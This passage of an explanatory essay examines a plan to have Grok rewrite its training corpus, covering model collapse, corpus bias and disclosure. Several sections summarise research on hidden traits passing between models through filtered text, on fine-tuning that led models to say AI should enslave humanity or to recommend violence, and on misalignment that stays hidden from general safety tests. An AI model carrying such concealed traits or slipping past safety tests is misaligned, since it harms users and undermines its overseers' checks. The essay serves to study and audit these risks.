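|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A word that appears once is about as likely to be lost from a corpus of a trillion words as from one of a million. Real language models do more than copy frequencies, so the table is only a rough guide, but it shows why rare material disappears first. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

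### What keeping the originals changes

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage of 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on real text. Later models did 20 to 28 points worse when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it. The models that kept the 10% were trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain all of the difference.

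Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as well as some that the first model would never have produced. In a corpus that is supposed to be more accurate, the first change can remove rare facts and the second can introduce new errors.

The main reply came from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on test stories rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. Using larger and larger sets of purely model-written stories slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it.

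Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that accumulating data limits the error in linear models, which are much simpler than language models. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set at that point and add an error proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error never rises more than 64% above its level after the first round.

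GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment, so it shows the value of keeping a fixed source rather than of human writing as such. For a model meant to learn about the world, though, keeping a fixed source mostly means keeping human writing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also calls a high enough share of real data essential for keeping models stable.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, from a catastrophic rise in average error to the disappearance of rare data. They argue that a catastrophe is unlikely because developers do not delete their old data each time they train a model. They do expect some rare data to disappear, though they cannot say how much, and warn that subgroups often bear the harm.

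Musk's plan might break the assumption behind this reassurance, because he said nothing about keeping the originals in the mixture.

But Grok would also have an advantage over the models in the collapse experiments, because it would work from the whole source page. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) report the closest test of a single rewriting pass in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on ordinary web pages, reworded web pages, textbooks that a model had written from outlines and keywords, and mixtures of these. Models trained only on reworded pages predicted human text about as well as models trained on the original pages. Models trained only on the textbooks did clearly worse, as the theory of collapse predicts.

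A source page therefore seems to give a lot of protection. When Grok corrects a sentence and copies the rest, its work is close to rewording. The risk is probably higher when it adds "missing" information from memory, because that is closer to the textbooks.

Kang and colleagues projected that larger models trained only on reworded text would fall behind those trained on web pages. They also found that the best mixture contained about 30% reworded text, well below the 60% to 80% that Niklaus and colleagues recommend. The two groups used different rewording prompts and different measures of success, so neither figure is a safe guide for Grok, but both results support keeping some original text.

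### One rewrite or a chain of rewrites

Kang and colleagues tested only one round, but Musk's plan could involve many, with each new Grok correcting the corpus again. The result would depend on which version each Grok starts from.

If every rewrite drops 2% of the facts that appear on only one page, about 18% of those facts will be gone after ten rewrites when each Grok works from its predecessor's version. The loss stays at about 2% if each Grok works from the human originals. Mistakes add up in the same way. A new Grok might correct its predecessor's misreading of a page if it has the original, but without the original it has only the misreading to work from.

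SpaceXAI could avoid most of this by keeping the original texts and rewriting from them each time, even if it never trains on them directly. Storing them would cost little compared with rewriting them. No published experiment has tested this method over many generations, but it removes the repeated copying that causes collapse in the simple cases.

Model-written text is harder to keep out of new web data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that the internet is filling up with synthetic text that is indistinguishable from real data. A crawl from 2026 also includes Grokipedia and Grok's posts on X, so Grok would have written some of the "originals" in the next corpus. Crawls from before 2022 are safer, but they don't cover recent events.

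### What a single rewrite can lose

Even one rewrite of the original page can leave things out. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to turn web documents into Wikipedia-style articles. The originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the articles 708, a 43% cut. A limit of 1,024 tokens per article explains part of the difference, and some of the missing text was surely repetition. But a cut that large could also have removed a lot of detail, and a later model trained only on the articles can't learn details they omit.

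The rewriting also narrows the language. Kang and colleagues found a slightly smaller range of words in model-written text than in ordinary web pages. The web's wider vocabulary did not produce better models in their tests, so a developer guided by such tests would have little reason to preserve it. The loss would still matter to someone who asks Grok about a regional dialect, or wants a letter that sounds as if someone from a particular place wrote it.

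Keeping the originals does not fully solve this problem. In an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each round's output to the original photographs. The new images still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include smaller ones such as glasses.

A rewriter can also remove minority views systematically, without any random loss. Suppose 80 of 100 pages about a fictional mill blame its closure on the union's wage demands and 20 blame falling exports. A model trained on those pages would learn both explanations. If Grok thought the wage explanation more likely and rewrote each page to match, all 100 would blame wages. Random copying would probably take dozens of rounds to eliminate a view found on 20 pages, but a consistent rewriter could do it in one.

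Grok could instead report the disagreement on every page. That would preserve the minority view, but the next model would train on the same balanced summary 100 times, and no longer on the supporters' own arguments for each explanation. The 100 pages would also stop being independent evidence, because Grok could repeat one mistake on all of them.

Musk's plan relies on Grok alone to rewrite the corpus, but using several different models might help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, cites research in which models became more fragile when their training text came from a few synthetic sources rather than many. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes a similar case about "knowledge collapse", a continuous narrowing of ideas.

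### Preferences hidden in harmless text

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an odder effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment. Cloud's team used a system prompt to tell a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls. They had it write sequences of numbers and filtered out any that referred to the trait. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining sequences. After training, the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

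The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. An easy way for the student to imitate those numbers is to change internally as the teacher did, which also gives it a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this, under certain conditions, for students that share the teacher's initial weights.

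Gisler and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to Musk's plan, in which the teacher model paraphrased text. They gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, told it to love a particular animal, and asked it to reword the sentences faithfully. A second model discarded any rewording that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rewordings.

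The student's preference was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles than that of a student trained on rewordings from a teacher with no such instruction. The increase was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. Training on a dolphin-loving teacher's accurate paraphrases of statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" still raised students' preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers also transferred through paraphrases in another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

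A model that rewrites a corpus also works under instructions. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. If xAI gave the rewriting model a similar instruction, these experiments suggest that it might influence the next model even through pages about chemistry or football. So far this is speculation, since researchers have tested paraphrasing only with preferences for animals and found little or no effect for most of them.

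### Do two versions of Grok count as the same model?

The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this matters, using small open models called Pythia and sequences of numbers. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every student in a control group:

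| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually tiny. There were exceptions, including a rise of 44.8 points in one student that differed in size from its teacher. The strongest results between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

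A full retraining of Grok would probably fall into the weaker categories. The base model of Grok 4.5 is much larger than its predecessor, so the two can't have started from the same weights. Grok 4.6, however, began as a copy of Grok 4.5 and trained on that model's work, a combination that favours subliminal learning. The company has not reported a test for inherited traits. Musk's "retrain on that" could also mean further training of an existing Grok on the rewritten pages, which would cost less and create the same situation.

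Some researchers doubt that the effect matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model named the wolf in 8.9%.

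Tang and colleagues got the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The sensitivity to prompts is the better reason for doubt, because a trait that appears only when the conversation resembles the training text would have less influence on Grok's everyday answers. It would also be easier to miss in tests, though.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

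Unlike subliminal learning, where the content of the training text is harmless, emergent misalignment begins with text that teaches bad behaviour on one narrow subject, and the behaviour then spreads to others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without telling the user.

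The trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others recommended violence. The researchers selected the questions, so 20% is not the rate an ordinary user would see.

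Faulty code alone did not cause the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) points out that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would harm a user without telling them.

Later work found the effect with other subjects, and found that it varies a lot:

- Llama 3.3 70B went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after training on risky financial material, in an experiment from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).
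- Training on a selected 5% of the bad examples led to a misalignment rate of 20% or as much as 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the result as broad but uneven across test questions.

Li, Dai and colleagues offer an explanation for the unevenness in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the base model's internal representation. The closer the question was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". The format of the training data also made a big difference.

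A slanted corpus might have the same effect. Training on bad medical advice can also cause emergent misalignment, so the trigger does not have to be an obvious crime like planting a security hole. A corpus that repeatedly gave readers false information might teach the next model that misleading people is normal.

The comparison has an important weakness, though. In the experiments, an assistant harms the person it is talking to, whereas a slanted encyclopedia article has no assistant or user and presents its claims as sincere. If presenting insecure code as teaching material was enough to prevent the effect, a page that blames the union for closing the Halvern mill seems unlikely to make a model recommend violence. The distance results suggest that a slant would still spread, but mostly to other political and historical questions. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models they trained on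 Grokipedia shifted politically, but did not test them for misalignment.

Rewritten text in which an AI answers questions, such as web pages reworded as questions and answers, would be more likely to cause trouble. If those answers were misleading, they would resemble the text used in the experiments much more closely than an encyclopedia article does.

### From finetuning to pretraining

Nearly all of these experiments on hidden traits and misalignment fine-tuned a finished model on a few thousand similar examples, often in several passes. Pretraining starts from random weights and covers every subject, and post-training follows it. For subliminal learning to work during pretraining, the rewriter's trait would have to leave a consistent trace across much of the corpus, the new model would have to respond to that trace, and the effect would have to survive post-training.

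The first condition is plausible if one model with one set of instructions rewrites everything. Tang and colleagues have some evidence on the second. They used copies of Pythia saved at different points in its pretraining as students. Very early copies picked up almost nothing, even from strong teachers. In the experiments with numbers, transfer stayed weak until it rose sharply later in pretraining. Rewritten text near the end of pretraining is therefore a bigger concern than the same text at the start. Nobody has tested the third condition for a trait acquired this way in pretraining.

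A pretraining corpus might make a model more susceptible to emergent misalignment when it is later trained on bad examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in a small artificial system, where researchers could control the whole corpus. They varied the share of text showing an alternative behaviour, gave the models alignment training, and then trained them to misbehave on one task. The share made little difference to how far the misbehaviour spread when the task was easy, but when it was hard, a measure of the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. The system was far simpler than a language model trained on the web, so the result shows only that such an influence is possible.

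### Which safeguards have worked

Checking the text for unwanted content is not enough to stop subliminal learning. Gisler and colleagues used strict checks on meaning and a keyword filter, and the teacher's preferences still passed to the student. A more targeted method is to find the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written something different. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of the transfer disappears when the student does not train on those tokens. But a developer has to know which traits to compare, and a company worried about unknown traits in Grok doesn't know them.

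Using an unrelated model for the rewriting is simpler, and the Pythia results suggest it would remove most of the effect. It would protect less well if the new model learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models in that case. A rewritten corpus contains only text, but developers use such probabilities in post-training.

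Methods for detecting hidden traits are at an early stage. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the weight changes a text would cause in training correlate with the trait of the teacher that wrote it. An auditor might use this correlation to examine a corpus before training. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the rewriting model itself for undesirable traits. Those tests should also cover related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also shift towards traits similar to its teacher's.

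The benign framing that Betley and colleagues tested is the clearest success against emergent misalignment, but it works only if the developer knows which examples are bad. In the Llama model trained on financial material, adjusting internal activity towards honesty cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites a comparison of methods applied during training, none of which fully confined the misbehaviour to its original subject.

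Mixing good data with bad can hide misalignment from general safety tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, 10% to 30% of them harmful ones for fish and the rest harmless ones without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they did when a question contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and more often as the share of harmful recipes rose. A Grok trained on a mostly sound corpus could likewise pass a general safety test, so its testers would also need to ask about the subjects that the rewriting changed most.

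## Who decides what counts as an error?

An editor can check in a company register when a cotton mill opened, but no document settles whether to call a political group by the name it uses for itself, or whether a scandal belongs in the first paragraph of a biography. Grok would have to decide such questions on millions of pages, and under Musk's plan its decisions would count as corrections, just as fixing a wrong date would.

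Two Wikipedia articles on abortion show how much these choices matter. Sanger (2026), in *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia*, had Claude pick out biased statements from the openings of 20 articles on divisive topics. The article on abortion-rights movements said they "seek to represent and support women". The one on anti-abortion movements described them as "advocating against the practice of abortion and its legality". Neither is false, but readers learn whom the first group wants to help and only what the second group opposes. Grok could balance the two by adding that the second group wants to protect "fetuses" or "unborn children", but either term would please one side and annoy the other.

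Musk makes the same point about propaganda. In Speak's transcript of the October 2025 podcast, he says it can consist of "technically true" facts that give a misleading picture of a person or event. Many of his critics would agree, but they disagree with him about who should decide what the fair picture is.

The choice of sources often determines what counts as an error before Grok starts writing. Paoli reports in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* (2025) that Musk has objected to Wikipedia's use of The New York Times and NPR. Grokipedia gives more weight to what people publish about themselves. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) compares the two encyclopedias' entries on the article's writer, whose personal website accounts for 23 of the 98 citations on Grokipedia and 3 of the 29 on Wikipedia. People know the details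 of their own lives, but this weighting also lets public figures, including Musk, supply the encyclopedia's account of their motives.

In *Abolish source blacklists*, Sanger tells the recent history of the American news media twice. In the first version, talk radio and partisan websites spread misinformation until Wikipedia's editors had to list the sources they could not trust. In the second, a press run mostly by Democrats dropped any pretence of neutrality around 2016, and the list shut out the outlets that challenged that press. Both versions include the rise of Fox News, the 2016 election and Brexit. Confirming every date in both would not determine which one a model should write.

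### The case for letting Grok correct the record

Musk's supporters can point out that no developer trains on a neutral corpus. Filters that rank web pages by quality favour some writers over others, and Wikipedia's editors choose what its pages say before any developer collects them. David Sacks argued in September 2025 that left-wing activists block reasonable corrections to Wikipedia's biographies, and that developers then treat the site as a trusted source of training data. If somebody's judgement shapes the corpus anyway, supporters can fairly ask why it should be that of Wikipedia's editors.

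There is decent evidence that Wikipedia leans left on American politics. For *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), Rozado collected Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly the names of politicians, journalists and institutions. GPT-3.5 then rated whether each paragraph treated the person or institution positively, neutrally or negatively. Wikipedia was somewhat more negative about right-of-centre members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists than about left-of-centre ones. He found no such difference for British MPs or American think tanks. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the report.

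Bayer's (2024) review credits Rozado with not hand-picking the terms, but points out that he did not compare the model's ratings with those of human experts. Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American, while Wikipedia's editors come from all over the world. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, made a similar point in 2006. He thought the editors might be slightly more liberal than the American population, but called the idea that neutrality required matching that population "preposterous".

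Bayer's more basic objection is that Rozado treats equal sentiment as neutral. If politicians on one side had been involved in more scandals, an accurate encyclopedia would look biased by this measure. Individual records clearly affect the scores. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative score and Scott Morrison tied for the most positive, although both led Australia's main conservative party.

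Other methods give similar results. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* describes how Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu searched just over 70,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics for phrases that one party uses more than the other, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. The articles leaned Democratic on average, though less so over time. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles with Encyclopædia Britannica's on the same subjects. Wikipedia's were more Democratic in slant and more biased overall, but the gap in bias shrank as an article went through more revisions. Measured per word, the two encyclopedias hardly differed, because Wikipedia's articles were longer.

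In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza (2022) scored the news outlets Wikipedia cites by the politics of their Facebook followers, from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative. Wikipedia's citations averaged −0.51, about halfway between moderate and liberal, and differences in the outlets' factual reliability did not explain the liberal lean. The score describes an outlet's audience rather than its articles, and the citations date from 2020.

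Sanger's experiment with Claude is weaker evidence, because his prompt asked for the two most biased statements in each article and so assumed that each contained bias. Claude did drop five candidate articles it considered reasonably fair. But Sanger did not repeat the exercise on another encyclopedia, and Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) stress in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that neutrality can only be measured against a baseline. Most of the paper's authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia.

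Together, these studies support the complaint that Wikipedia has a mild to moderate leftward slant on American politics. They provide much less evidence about Wikipedia's other articles, or about the rest of a web crawl, which also includes Fox News and Breitbart.

A model's most attractive advantage over volunteers is that it could apply one standard everywhere. The tone of a Wikipedia article depends partly on who wrote it. A model could compare articles on opposing movements and rewrite them so that each described its movement by what it wants, which would have caught the difference between the two abortion articles. Volunteers could hardly do this across millions of pages. But Grok has not been this consistent in practice. It gave opposite verdicts on the same blog post when handling edits to Charlie Savage's Grokipedia entry. Even a consistent model would slant every page if its standard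 were slanted.

Sanger shares Musk's complaint about Wikipedia but wants a different remedy. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger says articles should not take sides on divisive topics, even when one side dominates universities or the mainstream media. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses* sets out his proposal for several competing articles on a subject, each written from a declared point of view. Musk wants a single corrected text, which on a divisive topic means taking a side. Applied to a training corpus, Sanger's idea would mean keeping the rival accounts and labelling them.

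### The case against a single corrector

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called Musk's June 2025 announcement "straight out of 1984" and accused him of planning to rewrite history because he could not get Grok to share his beliefs. In George Orwell's novel, clerks at the Ministry of Truth alter old newspapers to fit the ruling party's current line. Musk made a similar comparison on the October podcast, when he said that Twitter's former trust and safety group had been like "the ministry of truth".

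Musk's defenders can reply that Orwell's clerks destroy the originals, while xAI would change only its own copies. The old pages would stay online, and other developers could still train on them. That is a good answer to the charge of rewriting history, but it is less reassuring for people who rely on Grok, because when Grok answers from memory, nothing in the answer shows that it learned from an altered page.

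Musk also has a conflict of interest. Any large corpus contains a great deal about him, his companies, their competitors and the officials who regulate them, and his own company would be correcting all of it. Rosenbaum reports in *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales isn’t worried about Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* that Wales mocked Grokipedia's "praise of the genius of Elon Musk".

Wikipedia also has editors with grudges. One of the podcast's hosts complained that biographies there slowly fill up with material from people the subject has fired or beaten in business. Newspapers have owners with interests to protect. But other editors can undo a hostile change on Wikipedia, and a newspaper's owner cannot rewrite the archives of its rivals. Neither limit applies to a company correcting its private copy of everyone's text.

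Wikipedia's defence rests on its process more than on the fairness of any one article. Under its policy, as Johnson and colleagues explain, editors should represent all significant views from reliable sources in proportion to their prominence. Editors should describe a controversy rather than resolve it. Anyone can change a passage they object to, and anyone else can change it back, since the page history keeps earlier versions. The two sides then argue on the article's public talk page, and can bring in other editors by taking the dispute to a noticeboard.

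Both Koreans and Chinese claim the ancient kingdom of Balhae as part of their history, and the Korean and Chinese editions of Wikipedia frame it differently, according to a study summarised by Bayer. In the English edition, editors from both countries debated how to describe it. That edition calls the kingdom multi-ethnic and has a separate article on the controversies. The researchers found that many contributors argued strategically, but that the resulting article was still close to what open, rational debate should produce.

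The process can also go badly. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* describes how Sanger proposed a group to bring more viewpoints to Wikipedia, then shared a link to the debate about it with his 91,000 followers on X. Other editors banned him indefinitely for trying to sway the discussion from outside. Sanger called this mob rule. He had a point about the procedure, because discussions about a ban should stay open for at least 72 hours and the first ban came sooner. An administrator lifted the ban, but it returned once the 72 hours had passed.

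Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* replies that Wikipedia's rules already allow balanced articles, but that writing them takes research, patience and cooperation. Sanger thinks most conservatives who worked on political topics have given up and left. If he is right, some of these open debates take place mainly among people who already agree.

A public process lets critics collect evidence of unfairness, though it can still be unfair. Journalists could report the early ban because the discussion was public. In the experiment with Claude, the criticism of the "White privilege" article draws on an editor's reply on the article's talk page. Nobody outside the company could collect similar evidence about a page that Grok had rewritten in a private corpus.

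Even Grokipedia offers more recourse than a rewritten training corpus would. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes finding a false claim in her Grokipedia entry that her research team had censored 22 million tweets. She reported it through the suggestion box and waited about two weeks for Grok to fix it. If Grok added the same claim to a page of training data, she would have no way to see it or report it.

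### Two official encyclopedias

Critics of the plan can point to encyclopedias that governments have used to control the record. Prospect cites the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, published from 1926 and meant to show the superiority of socialist culture. Its best-known correction came after the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, in 1953. The publisher sent subscribers new pages, including an enlarged entry on the Bering Sea, with instructions to cut out the article on Beria and insert these instead, so every subscriber knew what had changed.

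Ruwiki is a closer match, because it began as a copy of an existing corpus. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched it in June 2023 with articles from the Russian Wikipedia, which its editors then changed to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the originals. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75% of them, and nearly half of those changes affected only things like formatting, references or tags. But the originals of the changed articles drew 14.2% of page views on the Russian Wikipedia.

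About 44% of the changes concerned territory, sanctions or terminology connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Editors listed occupied places as part of Russia instead of Ukraine and removed words such as "war" and "invasion". They changed 77.5% of the pages linked to both countries. A general test of Ruwiki's accuracy would have missed most of these changes, since almost all of its text is identical to Wikipedia's. Like Musk, Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on a corrected reference work, in his case Ruwiki.

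The comparison with Musk is limited because Ruwiki follows the law of a state that can punish people for what they publish. Grok competes with other chatbots and its users can leave, though competition protects them only if they can tell that something has changed. Private challenges to official knowledge also have a better history than these two examples suggest. Louis XV suspended Diderot's *Encyclopédie* in 1752 for undermining royal authority, and its editors carried on in secret. But unlike Musk's plan, which has one contributor, the *Encyclopédie* had around 150 named contributors whose views ranged from radical to orthodox, and it printed their disagreements side by side.

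### Why a secret rewrite is hard to detect

Outsiders can test a published system prompt by running the model with and without a disputed sentence. A public encyclopedia takes longer to check, but researchers can still download it. Trokhymovych and colleagues used the page histories of both sites to find the last version they shared, then had software list every later change.

If the corpus is private, outsiders can't compare the rewritten text with the original. They also don't know which version of a web page Grok started from, or whether the company left the page out. They could ask Grok to continue a well-known passage and see which wording it produces, but this works only for text the model has memorised, and most pages don't appear often enough to be memorised.

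Access to the corpus would not be enough to find changes reliably without a systematic comparison. Only 0.96% of Ruwiki's articles had changes to their text, so an inspector who checked 100 randomly chosen articles would have about a 38% chance (0.9904¹⁰⁰) of finding none that had been changed.

### What the company could disclose

Four kinds of disclosure would make a check possible, though each has a gap that the others would have to fill:

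| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the rewriting model | Political assumptions, such as a presumption that the media are biased | How Grok applies the instructions |
| Source weights, meaning how much Grok trusts each source | Whether it favours one side's outlets or people's accounts of themselves | Slanted use of good sources |
| Samples of pages before and after rewriting | Changes in wording, emphasis and facts | Rare changes, if the sample is small |
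| A log of changes with reasons | Whether similar cases got similar treatment | Pages removed before the rewriting began |

The samples matter most because they show the actual decisions. Outsiders would have to choose the pages, since the company could otherwise pick flattering ones. Sampling 500 random pages instead of 100 would cut the chance of missing every altered article in a case like Ruwiki's to below 1%. Drawing extra pages from popular and disputed subjects would make sense, because both Ruwiki and Grokipedia made many of their changes there. The log would also have to remain available after later rewrites, unlike Grokipedia's.

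Copyright would stop the company from publishing much of its corpus, but the company could give auditors private access. It could also publish its rewrites of openly licensed pages, such as Wikipedia's, without asking permission.

Musk has himself argued for openness. On the podcast he praised Community Notes, the system that lets users of X attach corrections to posts, because its code and data are public and anyone can "recreate any community note" independently. A note also appears only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. His plan for the corpus, as he has described it so far, has neither safeguard.

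The EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation on how they obtained, selected and curated it. The EU's AI Office can request that documentation, so it could ask about factual rewriting, although the public would not necessarily see the answer.

The California law AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to what outsiders need. It requires developers to publish a general description of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data and whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had modified some texts to improve their accuracy, without showing any of the changes.

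xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. That is a reasonable worry about a full list of sources and their proportions, which competitors could copy. It is a much weaker reason for withholding a few hundred pages that show what Grok changed.
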